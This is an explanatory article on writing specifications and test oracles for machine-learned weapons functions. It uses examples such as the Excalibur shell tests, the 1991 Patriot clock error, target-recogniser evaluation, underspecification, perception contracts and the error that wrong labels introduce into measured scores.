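# Specifications and Test Oracles for Machine-Learned Weapons Functions

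## How weapons are tested against written requirements

Before armed forces buy a shell, a radar or a missile battery, they write down what it must do. Test organisations then fire or run the equipment and report whether it met these requirements. The method works well when engineers can work out the right behaviour in advance. But some functions of newer weapons, such as software that picks out tanks in an infrared picture or manoeuvres an aircraft in combat, come from training on data or experience rather than from rules a programmer wrote. It is much harder to write requirements for these *learned functions* and to find a reliable way of checking outputs against them.

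### From a requirement to a verdict

Excalibur is a 155-millimetre artillery shell that steers itself to its target by satellite navigation. For the Increment 1b version, the US Army set an accuracy of 10 metres and a reliability of 90 percent. Each figure is a *requirement*, a written statement of what a system must achieve.

Such a requirement can still be read in several ways. The ten-metre limit could apply to every round, to the average or to the median, and a tester has to know whether a shell that fails in flight counts as a very large miss or is excluded. Reports on the preceding version of the shell used different measures. *Excalibur*, a summary of the programme's tests in 2009, gives an average miss of under 10 metres for 28 rounds fired at ranges of 9 to 35 kilometres, 26 of them under GPS jamming. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) later reported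 a median miss of 3 metres, but only for "reliable rounds". A dud presumably doesn't affect that median and counts only against reliability.

A *specification* closes gaps of this kind. It is a statement precise enough to determine whether an output is acceptable for any input in scope. One for Excalibur might require every shell that functions to land within 10 metres of its aim point at any range up to 35 kilometres, with or without jamming. Deriving a test case from this is almost mechanical. A crew fires one shell at a surveyed point 32 kilometres away, with no jamming, and the expected result is an impact within 10 metres of that point. Someone then measures the distance from the point to the impact to determine whether the shell passes.

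A *test oracle* is whatever determines whether an observed output is correct. Here it is a measured distance and a limit. In other tests it may be a formula, a known answer, a rule or a human judge. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines it formally as a function that takes a sequence of inputs and observed responses and returns true or false. For a program that squares numbers, the oracle accepts an output *o* for an input *i* exactly when *o* = *i*². The function may be partial, returning no verdict for some inputs. The paper compares oracles with an imaginary one that is always right. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, so an unsound oracle passes some bad shells. It is complete if it accepts everything that is correct, so an incomplete oracle rejects some good shells. If no formula or rule will work, the last resort is to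 have a person judge the output.

Armed forces run such tests in two broad stages. *Developmental testing* takes place during design, to find faults and measure performance. For Excalibur, this stage included 84 firings from one Swedish and two American howitzers at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. Shephard Media's *Excalibur Ib continues to find its target* reported the maker's claim that most of those rounds landed within two metres of the target. In *operational testing*, real users try the weapon before it is fielded. The US Code, as published by GovInfo, defines this stage as a field test under realistic combat conditions to find out whether a weapon is effective and suitable for "typical military users". A major programme may not go beyond low-rate production until it has completed operational testing, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, Armed Forces*, a summary of the law as of September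 2026.

Defense Daily reported that soldiers from an active-duty artillery battalion fired the operational test of the Excalibur Increment 1b guided shell in early 2014. The Army's product manager told Inside Defense that they worked from a tactical scenario and fired ordinary shells alongside the guided ones. DOT&E's *Excalibur Increment 1b M982E1*, part of its report for the 2014 fiscal year, gives a median miss of 2.0 metres over all rounds and 3.7 metres for unjammed shots at 32 kilometres; the requirement was 10 metres or less. Estimated reliability was 97 percent, above the required 90 percent. DOT&E judged the shell effective and suitable, and the Army approved full-rate production a week after receiving its report.

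### The Patriot clock error of 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile struck a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot air defence battery there, which had been running for over 100 hours, did not engage the missile. The failure had an exact arithmetic cause, unlike the later incidents in which Patriot batteries mistook friendly aircraft for missiles. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits for the US Congress, traced that cause through the software, and its report *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) remains the standard account.

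When the Patriot's radar detected something that looked like a Scud, the computer predicted where the object would be a moment later and processed radar returns only from a small region around that point, called the range gate. If the object appeared inside the gate, the system treated it as a Scud and could fire. The prediction used the target's velocity and the time of the last detection. The system clock counted time in whole tenths of a second, and the program converted that count into a number with a fractional part. One tenth has no exact binary form, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits, so the converted time was slightly too low. GAO's figures imply an error of roughly a ten-millionth of a second per count. The error grew in proportion to running time, moving the range gate further from the target.

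| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Israeli crews had recorded data from their own Patriots and measured a 20 percent shift of the gate after 8 hours. Project officials told GAO that the system would lose a Scud once the shift reached 50 percent, which linear extrapolation puts at about 20 hours. The percentages and distances imply a gate roughly 275 metres deep. After 100 hours, the gate of the battery at Dhahran was off from the missile by about two and a half times that depth.

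Testing against a precise specification exposes this fault. The specification could require the converted time to agree with true elapsed time to within 0.05 seconds after any running time up to 100 hours. A tester could check this without waiting four days, by loading a count of 3.6 million tenths of a second into the conversion routine. The oracle is division by ten, which gives an expected 360,000 seconds, and the routine's answer is about a third of a second short.

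Nobody had set such a limit for a run that long. Engineers had designed the Patriot for use in Europe, where it would shoot down aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2 and move every few hours. In Saudi Arabia it stayed in place for days and faced missiles flying at about Mach 5. The Army received the Israeli data on 11 February and released corrected software on the 16th, but its officials did not work out how long a battery could run before it became useless. On 21 February the project office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how many hours that meant. Switching the system off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on the 26th, and the Army did not report an endurance test until after the war.

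The requirements did not state a running time, which is one of the *operating conditions*, the circumstances of use that affect performance. The failure was one of scope, because no test case covered the conditions in which the battery came to operate, although the right answer was never in doubt. GAO's *Software Challenges in Mission-Critical DOD Systems* described requirements definition as a recurring problem across US defence software, and found that some testers used inaccurate models or did not test the whole system together.

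### Training, validating and testing a target recogniser

A *target recogniser* is a learned function that finds objects in sensor data and assigns them to classes such as "tank" or "truck". Developers train it on examples instead of writing down what a tank looks like. The steps below follow the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025).

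1. Developers collect images, and people label each one: tank, truck, neither. For testing purposes the label is the *ground truth*, the answer treated as correct, though people do sometimes dispute it.
2. They set part of the collection aside as a test set, typically 10 to 30 percent, and do not touch it while the model is learning.
3. In *training*, an algorithm runs the model on labelled images and adjusts its internal numbers, or parameters, so that the outputs match the labels more closely. A vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters.
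4. In *validation*, developers run the model on images outside the current training portion. They use the results to choose settings such as the number of layers in a neural network. A common scheme divides the images into *k* groups, trains on all but one, checks on the one left out, and repeats until each group has had its turn.
5. When the validation results stop improving, developers fix the settings, usually train once more on everything except the test set, and then run the finished model on the test set.

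Separating test images from training images matters because a model with so many parameters can fit the peculiarities of its training images and do badly on new ones. Validation images are not independent either, because developers use them to choose settings. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of such systems, adds an independent test set to the ordinary one. Testers withhold this set from the developers. It shares no images with the other sets and includes examples unlike the training data. The manual focuses on systems that learn from labelled examples and does not cover those that learn by trial and error.

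Testers then count four outcomes in a table called a confusion matrix. A hypothetical test set might contain 1,000 images, 100 of which show a tank.

| | Output "tank" | Output "not a tank" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank in the image | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No tank in the image | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The *detection rate*, which machine-learning researchers call recall, is the share of real tanks that the recogniser finds, here 90 out of 100, or 90 percent. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of tankless images that it marks as tanks, here 45 out of 900, or 5 percent. *Precision* is the share of "tank" outputs that are right, here 90 out of 135, or about 67 percent. Overall accuracy is 94.5 percent, which is less impressive than it sounds because a program that always answered "not a tank" would score 90 percent.

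Precision also depends on how common tanks are. If the same recogniser is given 10,000 images, 100 of which show tanks, and both rates stay the same, it finds 90 tanks and raises 495 false alarms. Its precision drops to about 15 percent. Developers can lower the threshold for an output of "tank" to catch more tanks, but this generally produces more false alarms. How many more false alarms to accept in order to find more tanks is a military question, and the Department of Defense wants testers to check that the measure used in training reflects the users' answer.

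A requirement can set these rates, for instance a detection rate of at least 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of at most 5 percent in daylight at under three kilometres. The recogniser in the table would meet this requirement if the images came from those conditions. But neither the requirement nor any formula determines whether the output for a particular image is acceptable. The same distance rule applies to every Excalibur shell, whereas someone has to label each new image for the recogniser, because nobody has a complete written account of what counts as a tank in a picture.

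### Three assumptions behind the method

Testing against requirements rests on three assumptions, which for older weapons hold well enough that testers rarely need to mention them.

The first is that someone can state the correct output. Excalibur had a surveyed aim point and the Patriot's clock had true elapsed time.

The second is that results at tested points are evidence of performance at nearby points. If a shell lands accurately at 30 and 35 kilometres, testers infer that it will also do so at 32, and physics supports that inference. Statistical test design relies on the same assumption when it spreads a limited number of trials over the operating conditions and interpolates between them. Performance can change abruptly, as it does for aircraft near the speed of sound, but engineers usually know where to expect such changes. Even the Patriot error grew linearly, so a single reading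 at 8 hours was enough to predict failure at 20.

The third assumption is that the items tested are the same as the items fielded. Congress asked the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to report on the "items or components actually tested" (Justia, *2011 US Code*, 2011). Test results apply to the rest of the stock only if the factory keeps making the same item. For Excalibur, the Army ran a First Article Test with shells from early production before the operational test.

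### Rule-based and learned AI

Whether artificial intelligence upsets these assumptions depends on the kind. The Department of Defense's guidebook of February 2025 distinguishes programs whose rules people wrote from models that learn from data. The first group includes expert systems, search techniques and theorem provers. For a tester these are "just software", and standard software testing applies to them. They can still fail, as the Patriot's range-gate program did, but a tester can read their rules, derive expected results from them and trace a wrong output to a line of code.

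According to the department, the new problem comes almost entirely from learned models. It lists outputs that are hard to predict, sensitivity to small changes in the input, opaque workings, very large numbers of parameters, and a complicated dependence on the training data. Several of these properties bear directly on the second assumption. A learned model can perform well at two test points and fail between them, and in most cases no theory shows where it will fail. Interpolating between test points therefore tends to make such a model look more predictable than it is. The department recommends a separate search for worst cases, in which testers use each result to choose the next test.

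A programme can freeze a machine-learned model after testing, so that the weapon carries the same file that passed, as with hand-written code. The guidebook therefore goes too far when it says of the third assumption that, because developers will keep retraining these systems, "fixed test configurations are a thing of the past" as a general rule. Frequent changes are also not unique to machine learning, since the Army modified the Patriot's software six times during the conflict with Iraq. Retraining differs from a patch because it can change every parameter at once, whereas a programmer can identify the lines a patch altered and reason about their effects. The Department of Defense also notes in its manual that repeated training on the same inputs may produce different models.

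## Why target recognition cannot be fully specified

Nobody can state the correct output of a target recogniser for every input, at least not in terms of the numbers that the software receives. The argument has four steps:

1. "Tank" has no complete definition in terms of pixels or radar returns.
2. Developers therefore supply labelled examples instead of a definition.
3. The examples leave open what the recogniser should do with images that fall between them or beyond them.
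4. A model can therefore match every example and still follow the wrong rule.

### From vehicles to pixels

A manual can define a tank well enough for soldiers as a tracked, armoured vehicle with a large gun in a turret, but software receives an image as a list of numbers. A grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 10,000 numbers, each from 0 to 255, and the number of possible lists is more than 24,000 digits long. *CAMUS* (2019), a proposal for specifying camera-based driving systems, points out that every such list is technically an image, although few of them make sense and nobody can describe which ones. A rule that found every pedestrian or every tank in these images without mistakes would already do the job that developers train the network to do.

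Defining an object by its parts leaves the parts to be defined, which *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) calls the grounding problem. An engineer can write an exact logical formula for a pedestrian in terms of head, torso, arms and legs, but "leg" has no definition in pixels. The same is true of "turret" in a formula for a tank. Engineers can still write partial rules. For example, no tank is 40 metres long, so a system with range data can discard an object of that size. Such rules prevent some wrong outputs but do not settle the remaining cases.

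*VERIFAI* (2019), which introduced a toolkit for analysing AI-based systems, describes writing a formal specification for perception as "extremely difficult, if not impossible". "Extremely difficult" is easier to defend than "impossible", because exact rules for turning pixels into labels do exist, and a trained network is one. But the network's parameters describe what one model does, and nobody can tell by reading them whether the model does what it should.

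*CAMUS* proposes using a simulator in place of the missing definition. The developer places a digital pedestrian at a chosen spot and the simulator draws the picture, so the right answer is known from the start. An engineer can then check a property such as "the model avoids every pedestrian that this simulator draws". For a weapon, this approach would define tanks as one simulator draws them. The Department of Defense warns in its guidebook that machine-learned systems respond to fine details of their input that people and older software ignore. A simulator realistic enough to test an older system may therefore not be realistic enough to test a recogniser.

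### Examples in place of a definition

Most developers use labelled pictures, which leave part of the task unspecified. Suppose a recogniser reduces each picture to two numbers. The first, *s*, is 1 if the picture contains the outline of a tank and 0 if not. The second, *b*, is 1 if the ground is grass and 0 if it is sand. In the training pictures, every tank stands on grass, and every picture without a tank shows sand. The recogniser computes the score *a*·*s* + *c*·*b*, using weights *a* and *c* that training has to find, and answers "tank" if the score is above one half.

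Any two weights that add up to 1 fit every training picture perfectly. The recogniser uses only the outline, as intended, when *a* = 1 and *c* = 0, but only the grass when *a* = 0 and *c* = 1. The second model misses every tank on sand and reports empty meadows as tanks, yet both models give the same results on every test picture from the same collection. A few pictures of tanks on sand would reveal the difference, but someone has to suspect the grass first, and a real network has millions of weights instead of two.

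Something close to this happened with MSTAR, a set of radar images of military vehicles that the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the research agency DARPA released in the late 1990s. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) notes that the images of one vehicle class often share the same background, so the radar echoes from the ground around a vehicle, called clutter, help to predict its class. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) attributes this to how the images were collected.

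*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) reviews the evidence. One group trained a network on background clutter alone, and it still named the right class more than 40 percent of the time, well above random guessing. Another group removed the clutter from the images given to a trained classifier, and its accuracy fell from 98 to 33 percent. Masking the vehicle instead reduced accuracy to 27 percent.

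The drop to 33 percent probably overstates how much the classifier relied on the background, because a vehicle without surroundings is unlike anything in the training set. The clutter-only network avoids that problem, but it shows only that the background contains usable information, and a network trained on whole images might use less of it. Together, the two results are good evidence that high MSTAR scores depend partly on the ground under the vehicles.

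In a better-known story, the US Army trained a neural network to find tanks among trees, then discovered that it had learned to distinguish the weather or the time of day instead. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online investigation, concludes that this "probably never happened". *Detecting Tanks* quotes a version printed in 1992, which already calls the story a "legend", and a contributor to the online discussion *machine learning and unintended consequences* could find nothing earlier. These informal searches may have missed an older source. Even if the story is true, MSTAR is the better example because anyone can repeat the experiments.

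### Equal scores, different models

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed that models trained on the same data often go wrong in different ways, which suggests that the fault does not lie only in the data. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on a test set from the same source as the training data. They compare this to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. The equation *a* + *c* = 1 is the simplest case, with two unknowns and infinitely many solutions.

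They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. They also made 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, from the same pre-trained starting point, varying only the random choices in the last stage of training. They then ran all the copies on ordinary test images and on *stress tests*, which check behaviour that the ordinary test does not cover. Some stress tests used the ordinary test images with heavy artificial damage. Another, ObjectNet, used photographs of familiar objects in varied settings.

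| Test | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation between copies) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation between copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet images | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavy pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

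The 50 copies of ResNet-50 scored almost the same on ordinary images. On pixelated images, the spread in their scores was more than 20 times as large, and if the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst copies were about ten percentage points apart. A copy's score on ordinary images did not reliably predict how well it would do on damaged ones. On average, two copies gave different answers for 16 percent of the ordinary images and 51 percent of the images in ObjectNet.

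The table also shows that pixelation lowered ResNet-50's score by about 56 points on average, and that all the copies shared most of that loss. The seed accounts for a few points either way. Underspecification explains only why some copies do worse than others, while the overall drop comes from the new conditions.

The group's experiment with eye photographs is the closest parallel to a weapon that may later receive a new sensor. They trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training set. Performance varied more between copies on this camera than on the ordinary test set. Two copies gave probabilities that matched the actual frequency of disease about equally well on the familiar cameras, but how well they matched differed markedly between the two on the new camera.

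A programme that accepts a recogniser on its ordinary test score has no grounds for choosing between such copies, so it gets whichever one the seed produced. D'Amour and colleagues recommend explicit tests for every required behaviour that the ordinary score does not guarantee. This works well for pixelation, but only if someone has thought to test for it.

ResNet-50 is an old network, but later work suggests the problem persists. *Finding Multiple Interpretations in Datasets* (2026) describes a search for models that perform well for different reasons. On breast-cancer data, the search found three models that shared none of their most important genes with the models from ten ordinary training runs. *Perturb and Correct* (2026) uses this effect as a warning signal. The method randomly changes one layer of a trained network and adjusts the next layer to compensate, so that the variants agree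 on familiar data. If they disagree on a new input, the training data probably did not determine the answer.

This also matters to buyers, because a contractor who compares one copy of a new recogniser with one copy of the old one may report an improvement that is due to chance. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), a preliminary simulation study of medical imaging, estimates how much more evidence is needed to claim that one model beats another once the variation between random seeds is counted.

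### Lookouts and detection rates

Armies have long relied on lookouts and gunners who learned to recognise tanks from pictures and exercises but could not define exactly what a tank looks like. Armies did not require such a definition before putting them on duty, so the lack of one is not enough by itself to disqualify a machine-learned recogniser.

An examination that is good enough for a gunner may not be enough for a model. An examiner who shows a gunner fifty pictures also knows a good deal about how people see, for example that someone who recognises a tank in sunshine will normally recognise it in light snow. D'Amour and colleagues point out that vision models often fail after changes that people do not find challenging, so the same score on the same pictures is weaker evidence about a model. An army may also install the same model in hundreds of vehicles, and a blind spot would then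 affect all of them, whereas a gunner's affects only one.

Testers can check whether a recogniser meets a required detection rate, such as 90 percent, but the rate does not specify which tanks it may miss. If 10 of 100 test images of tanks show them under camouflage nets, a recogniser that misses all 10 and finds the other 90 passes. Two recognisers that each find exactly 90 can disagree on as many as 20 tanks.

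If nets matter, the army should set a separate rate for tanks under nets, but it cannot do this for every combination of circumstances. Five factors with four settings each give 1,024 combinations, and testing each combination on 100 images would require more than 100,000 images.

### Perception contracts

Another response is to determine how large a perception error can be before the whole system becomes unsafe. Engineers can often define "unsafe" for a vehicle even when they cannot define "pedestrian" for its camera. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) builds on a precise version of this idea, the *perception contract*.

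The system has a learned perception module that estimates something about its surroundings, and a controller that acts on the estimate. Engineers first find a set *R* of safe states that the system can stay inside if its perception is perfect. The contract *M* then assigns to each true state *x* a set *M*(*x*) of permitted estimates. It has to meet two conditions:

- **Conformance.** For every state *x* in *R* and every environment that the contract covers, the module's actual estimate lies in *M*(*x*).
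- **Correctness.** For every state *x* in *R* and every estimate in *M*(*x*), the controller's next action keeps the system inside *R*.

If both conditions hold and the system starts inside *R*, no step can take it out.

Suppose a ground robot must stay at least 10 metres from a wall. At each step, its controller subtracts 10 from the camera's estimate of the distance in metres and moves the robot forward by half the remainder. If the estimate is below 10, the robot doesn't move. With a true distance *d* and an estimate *m* of at least 10, the robot ends the step at *d* − (*m* − 10)/2, which is at least 10 as long as *m* ≤ 2*d* − 10. The estimate can therefore be up to 20 metres too long when the robot is 30 metres from the wall, but only 2 metres too long when it is 12 metres away. If the camera overestimates by up to 3 metres in fog, this condition always holds at 13 metres or more but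 can fail closer in. The engineers then have to change the controller, improve the camera or keep the robot out of fog.

For a real camera, nobody can derive the error from first principles, so engineers build the contract from data:

1. Experts choose the environmental factors that matter most, such as rain or lighting.
2. Engineers record the module's estimates alongside the true states while varying these factors.
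3. They fit a function that encloses the estimates for each state, for instance with straight-line bounds or a decision tree.
4. They check by program analysis that the controller stays safe for every estimate inside the bounds.
5. They check conformance by comparing the bounds with recorded data.

*Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), which deals with aircraft that land by camera, describes a tradeoff in this procedure. Bounds wide enough to cover every error may be too loose to prove that the aircraft is safe, but tighter bounds may leave out errors that occur.

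A contract starts from the true state, which the system does not know during operation. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) therefore worked backwards from an estimate to a set of values that contains the true one "with high probability". A quadcopter that used these sets landed safely on its pad, while one with the baseline controller failed.

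Miao and colleagues applied a similar inversion to simulated cars and had the controller act on the most dangerous state in the set. Their correction prevented violations in 33 of the 45 scenarios where the original system had violated its safety limit. The corrected runs took 2.8 percent longer on average. Miao and colleagues suggest that the other 12 failed because the bounds did not cover the perception errors that occurred.

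Those 12 scenarios show where the method is weak. The safety proof depends on conformance, which engineers check on samples but do not prove. A contract also covers only the factors the experts listed, so one built for rain and fog guarantees nothing about dust.

All these examples concern distances and positions, where the size of an error can be measured, but calling an ambulance a tank is an error with no such size. A contract for target recognition would have to require that the recogniser not answer "tank" when the object is an ambulance. To check conformance, engineers would have to run the recogniser on labelled pictures of ambulances, as they would have done without the contract. Perception contracts are therefore more promising for landing, steering and tracking than for identifying targets.

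### Making "as well as a human" testable

When a definition is missing, human performance is a difficult standard to use instead. The Department of Defense's guidebook gives "detects targets as well as humans" as an example of a requirement that is difficult to establish. The phrase could refer to the best human or the average one, and to people's peak performance or their average performance. It could also mean only that the machine should be less likely to perform badly. The department adds that human baselines are ill-defined and vary especially widely for the tasks that AI is likely to take over.

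A usable requirement has to answer these questions before the test. One version, with invented figures, might read:

> In daylight at 1 to 3 kilometres, the recogniser shall detect at least 88 percent of the tanks in a sealed set of 2,000 infrared images, 400 of which show a tank. It shall report a tank in no more than 4 percent of the other images. In each of four listed conditions, with 100 tanks per condition, it shall detect at least 75 percent of the tanks.

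The figures would come from an earlier trial in which 20 qualified gunners looked at the same images for five seconds each, on the display they use in their vehicles.

| Question | Choice in this version |
|---|---|
| Which human? | The median of 20 qualified gunners |
| Peak or average performance? | The average over all images: 88 percent detected, 4 percent false alarms |
| Less likely to perform badly? | A minimum of 75 percent in every condition, the median gunner's rate in the hardest one |

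Each choice changes the standard the recogniser must meet. The best of the 20 gunners would set a higher standard than the median, and gunners at the end of a night shift would presumably set a lower one. The false-alarm limit is necessary because a recogniser that labelled everything a tank would detect every tank. The correct answers must come from a record of where the vehicles stood, because gunners who supplied the labels would be scored against their own answers.

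The test plan also has to allow for chance. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, a measured rate of 88 percent on 400 tanks is uncertain by about three points either way, and a rate of 75 percent on 100 tanks by more than eight. The army has to decide in advance whether the measured rate or the lower end of its confidence interval must reach the limit. Testers then no longer need gunners and can decide pass or fail from the images alone.

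### The GAO survey of October 2026

Some qualities the Department of Defense wants in its AI systems are harder to quantify than a detection rate. Its ethical principles require the systems to be "traceable" and "governable", for example, but the department acknowledges in its guidebook that measures for such qualities are not well established. A 2021 memorandum set out six "responsible AI" tenets for putting the principles into practice. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examined how the department applies them.

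GAO surveyed ten officials about ten projects, which included automatic target recognition. Four said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's responsible AI tenets, according to WSKG's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, and six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* adds that a majority reported taking at least initial steps to apply the tenets.

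These answers do not amount to four breaches of the rules. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage and that the tenets come from a memo, not a binding instruction. Help was also limited. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the office responsible for the tenets had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and that six of the ten surveyed parts of the department said shared resources and best practices would help them.

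Even a survey this small can show that the gap exists, because four officials who worked on these projects acknowledged it and had little reason to invent it. But ten cases are too few to show how common the gap is. The department reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, and GAO did not choose its ten at random. Even in a random sample, four out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent. "Not aligned" could also mean either that a requirement contradicts the tenets or that it leaves them out, and a fully aligned project could still have requirements that nobody can test.

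## Deciding whether an answer was right

Testing whether a target recogniser detects 90 percent of tanks requires someone to determine, for each image, whether the output was right. This can take more work than running the test, and any mistake in these judgements directly affects the score. Judging an Excalibur shell requires only measuring how far it landed from its target.

### The oracle problem

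The *oracle problem* is the difficulty of telling whether a program behaves correctly on a given input. In 1982, long before today's recognisers, the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker wrote about "non-testable" programs, which people write to find an answer they do not already have. A recogniser that searches pictures of enemy territory is such a program, because an army that already knew which objects were tanks would not need it.

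Barr and colleagues sort test oracles into four types by where the verdict comes from. The table adds an invented weapons example for each.

| Type of oracle | Source of the verdict | Weapons example |
|---|---|---|
| Specified | A formal statement of correct behaviour | A fuze must not arm before the shell has travelled 200 metres. |
| Derived | Other versions of the system, earlier runs or documents | After an update to its display, an air defence radar must produce the same tracks from last year's recordings as before. |
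| Implicit | General knowledge that applies to almost any program | A recogniser must not crash when the camera sends a black frame. |
| Human | A person's judgement | An imagery analyst decides whether the object in a picture is a tank. |

The survey counted 694 publications on oracles from 1978 to 2012. Of these, 317 dealt with specified oracles and only 56 with the case where no automatic oracle exists and a person has to judge. Target recognition falls mostly under that last case. Testers can automate only a small part of the work, such as checking for crashes.

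### Missing specifications and missing oracles

Suppose a picture shows a burnt-out tank with its turret lying beside it. The testers know what the object is, because they towed it there. But the specification is missing a rule for whether the recogniser should answer "tank", and no further photograph would settle that.

Another picture shows a dark shape under trees four kilometres away. The army's list of the vehicles that count as tanks is an adequate specification, so a right answer exists, but there is no oracle because nobody can tell which vehicle is under the trees.

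Someone has to decide what to call the wreck and write that decision into the labelling rules, because asking five more analysts will not settle it. Identifying the dark shape under the trees takes more information, perhaps from a patrol or a better sensor, which a longer rulebook will not provide.

Civilian datasets also have gaps in their specifications. Liem and Panichella (2020), in *Oracle Issues in Machine Learning and Where to Find Them*, used a dictionary database to look for related meanings among the 1,000 class names of the ImageNet recognition challenge. They found 11 pairs of possible synonyms, including "projectile" and "missile". Each image has only one official label, so a model can be marked wrong for calling a missile a projectile. Some pairs, such as "corn" and "acorn", are not real overlaps. A military class list that separates "armoured personnel carrier" from "infantry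 fighting vehicle" would need a rule for vehicles that fit both descriptions.

### Range truth and analyst truth

On a test range, the testers park the vehicles themselves and log the type and position of each one. This log, which can be called *range truth*, provides the correct answers. It can be wrong if a driver moves a tank after the survey, or if the camera's clock differs from the log's and a label ends up on the wrong vehicle. But testers can check for such mistakes, and the log includes tanks that nobody can see in the picture.

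Imagery from real operations usually has no such log. Analysts infer what was there from the picture, sometimes with the help of other pictures or reports. The result, *analyst truth*, tends to leave out the targets that are hardest to see.

Suppose an area contains 100 tanks and analysts find 80 of them. The recogniser finds 72 of those 80 and 5 of the 20 that the analysts missed. Its detection rate measured against the analysts' labels is 72 out of 80, or 90 percent, but its true rate is 77 percent. The five extra tanks also count as false alarms, although they are correct detections. The measured rate is too high because camouflage that hides tanks from analysts tends to hide them from the recogniser as well. If the recogniser used a sensor that could detect camouflaged tanks, the measured rate could be too low.

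Range truth is more reliable than analysts' labels, but it describes staged scenes. The Department of Defense requires independent test data to be "operationally representative", and images from real operations meet that requirement more easily than pictures of a few parked vehicles. Testers can check the analysts by giving them range images without the log, then comparing their labels with it. The resulting error rate probably underestimates the rate for operational imagery, where the scenes are more cluttered and the enemy is trying to hide.

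### How analysts label images and where they disagree

In a careful labelling effort, someone first writes a guide that defines the classes and gives rules for wrecks, decoys and half-hidden vehicles. Two or more people then label each image without seeing each other's answers, and a senior analyst settles the differences. ImageNet's builders used crowdsourcing, in which large numbers of people do small tasks online. Military images are normally too secret for this, so a few specialists have to label them all.

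A high rate of agreement can hide serious disagreement about the rare class. Suppose two analysts label 1,000 images and each marks 100 as showing a tank:

| | Analyst B: tank | Analyst B: no tank |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst A: tank | 75 | 25 |
| Analyst A: no tank | 25 | 875 |

If two people each mark 100 of the same 1,000 images as showing a tank, and 75 of those images are marked by both, they agree on 950 images, or 95 percent. But at least one of them saw a tank in 125 images, and they agree on only 75 of those, or 60 percent. Two people who each marked 100 images at random would agree on 82 percent of the images on average. *Cohen's kappa*, a common measure, corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the largest possible agreement above chance. Here kappa is (0.95 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.72, where 1 means perfect agreement.

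Some of the 50 disagreements will be slips, such as a click on the wrong button. Others show that the analysts read the guide differently, and the rest are different guesses about the same dark shape. The senior analyst should record which is which, because only a misreading calls for a clearer guide. (Experts also disagree about whether an attack is proportionate, where the argument is over values as well as facts.)

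A majority vote removes many errors. If three analysts each make independent errors on 5 percent of images, the majority is wrong on only about 0.7 percent. The improvement is much smaller when a blurred image leads all three to make the same mistake. The majority verdict also doesn't show whether the analysts disagreed. Barr and colleagues allow for a *probabilistic* oracle, which returns a number between 0 and 1 instead of a verdict, so testers could record a three-to-two vote as 0.6 and report results on disputed images separately.

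Labelling is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to do less of it. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (Marijan and Gotlieb, 2022) describes DeepGini, a method that picks out images for which the model gives similar probabilities to several classes. People label those first, since the model is likely to be wrong about them. This works well for finding faults, but it gives a poor estimate of the error rate because the chosen images are harder than average. It also means that people label the model's confident mistakes last.

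### How wrong labels change the measured error

Suppose a recogniser answers either "tank" or "not a tank" for 10,000 images and is wrong on 2 percent of them. The labels are wrong on 3 percent, and the two kinds of error are independent. The test records an error whenever output and label differ, which happens when exactly one of them is wrong:

0.02 × 0.97 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 0.0194 + 0.0294 = 0.0488

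The measured error is therefore about 4.9 percent, more than twice the true figure. In 294 of the 488 recorded errors, the recogniser was right and the label was wrong. On six images both are wrong, and because there are only two possible answers, they agree and the test counts the output as correct. A perfect recogniser would have a measured error of 3 percent on these labels, so it would fail a requirement of at most 2 percent.

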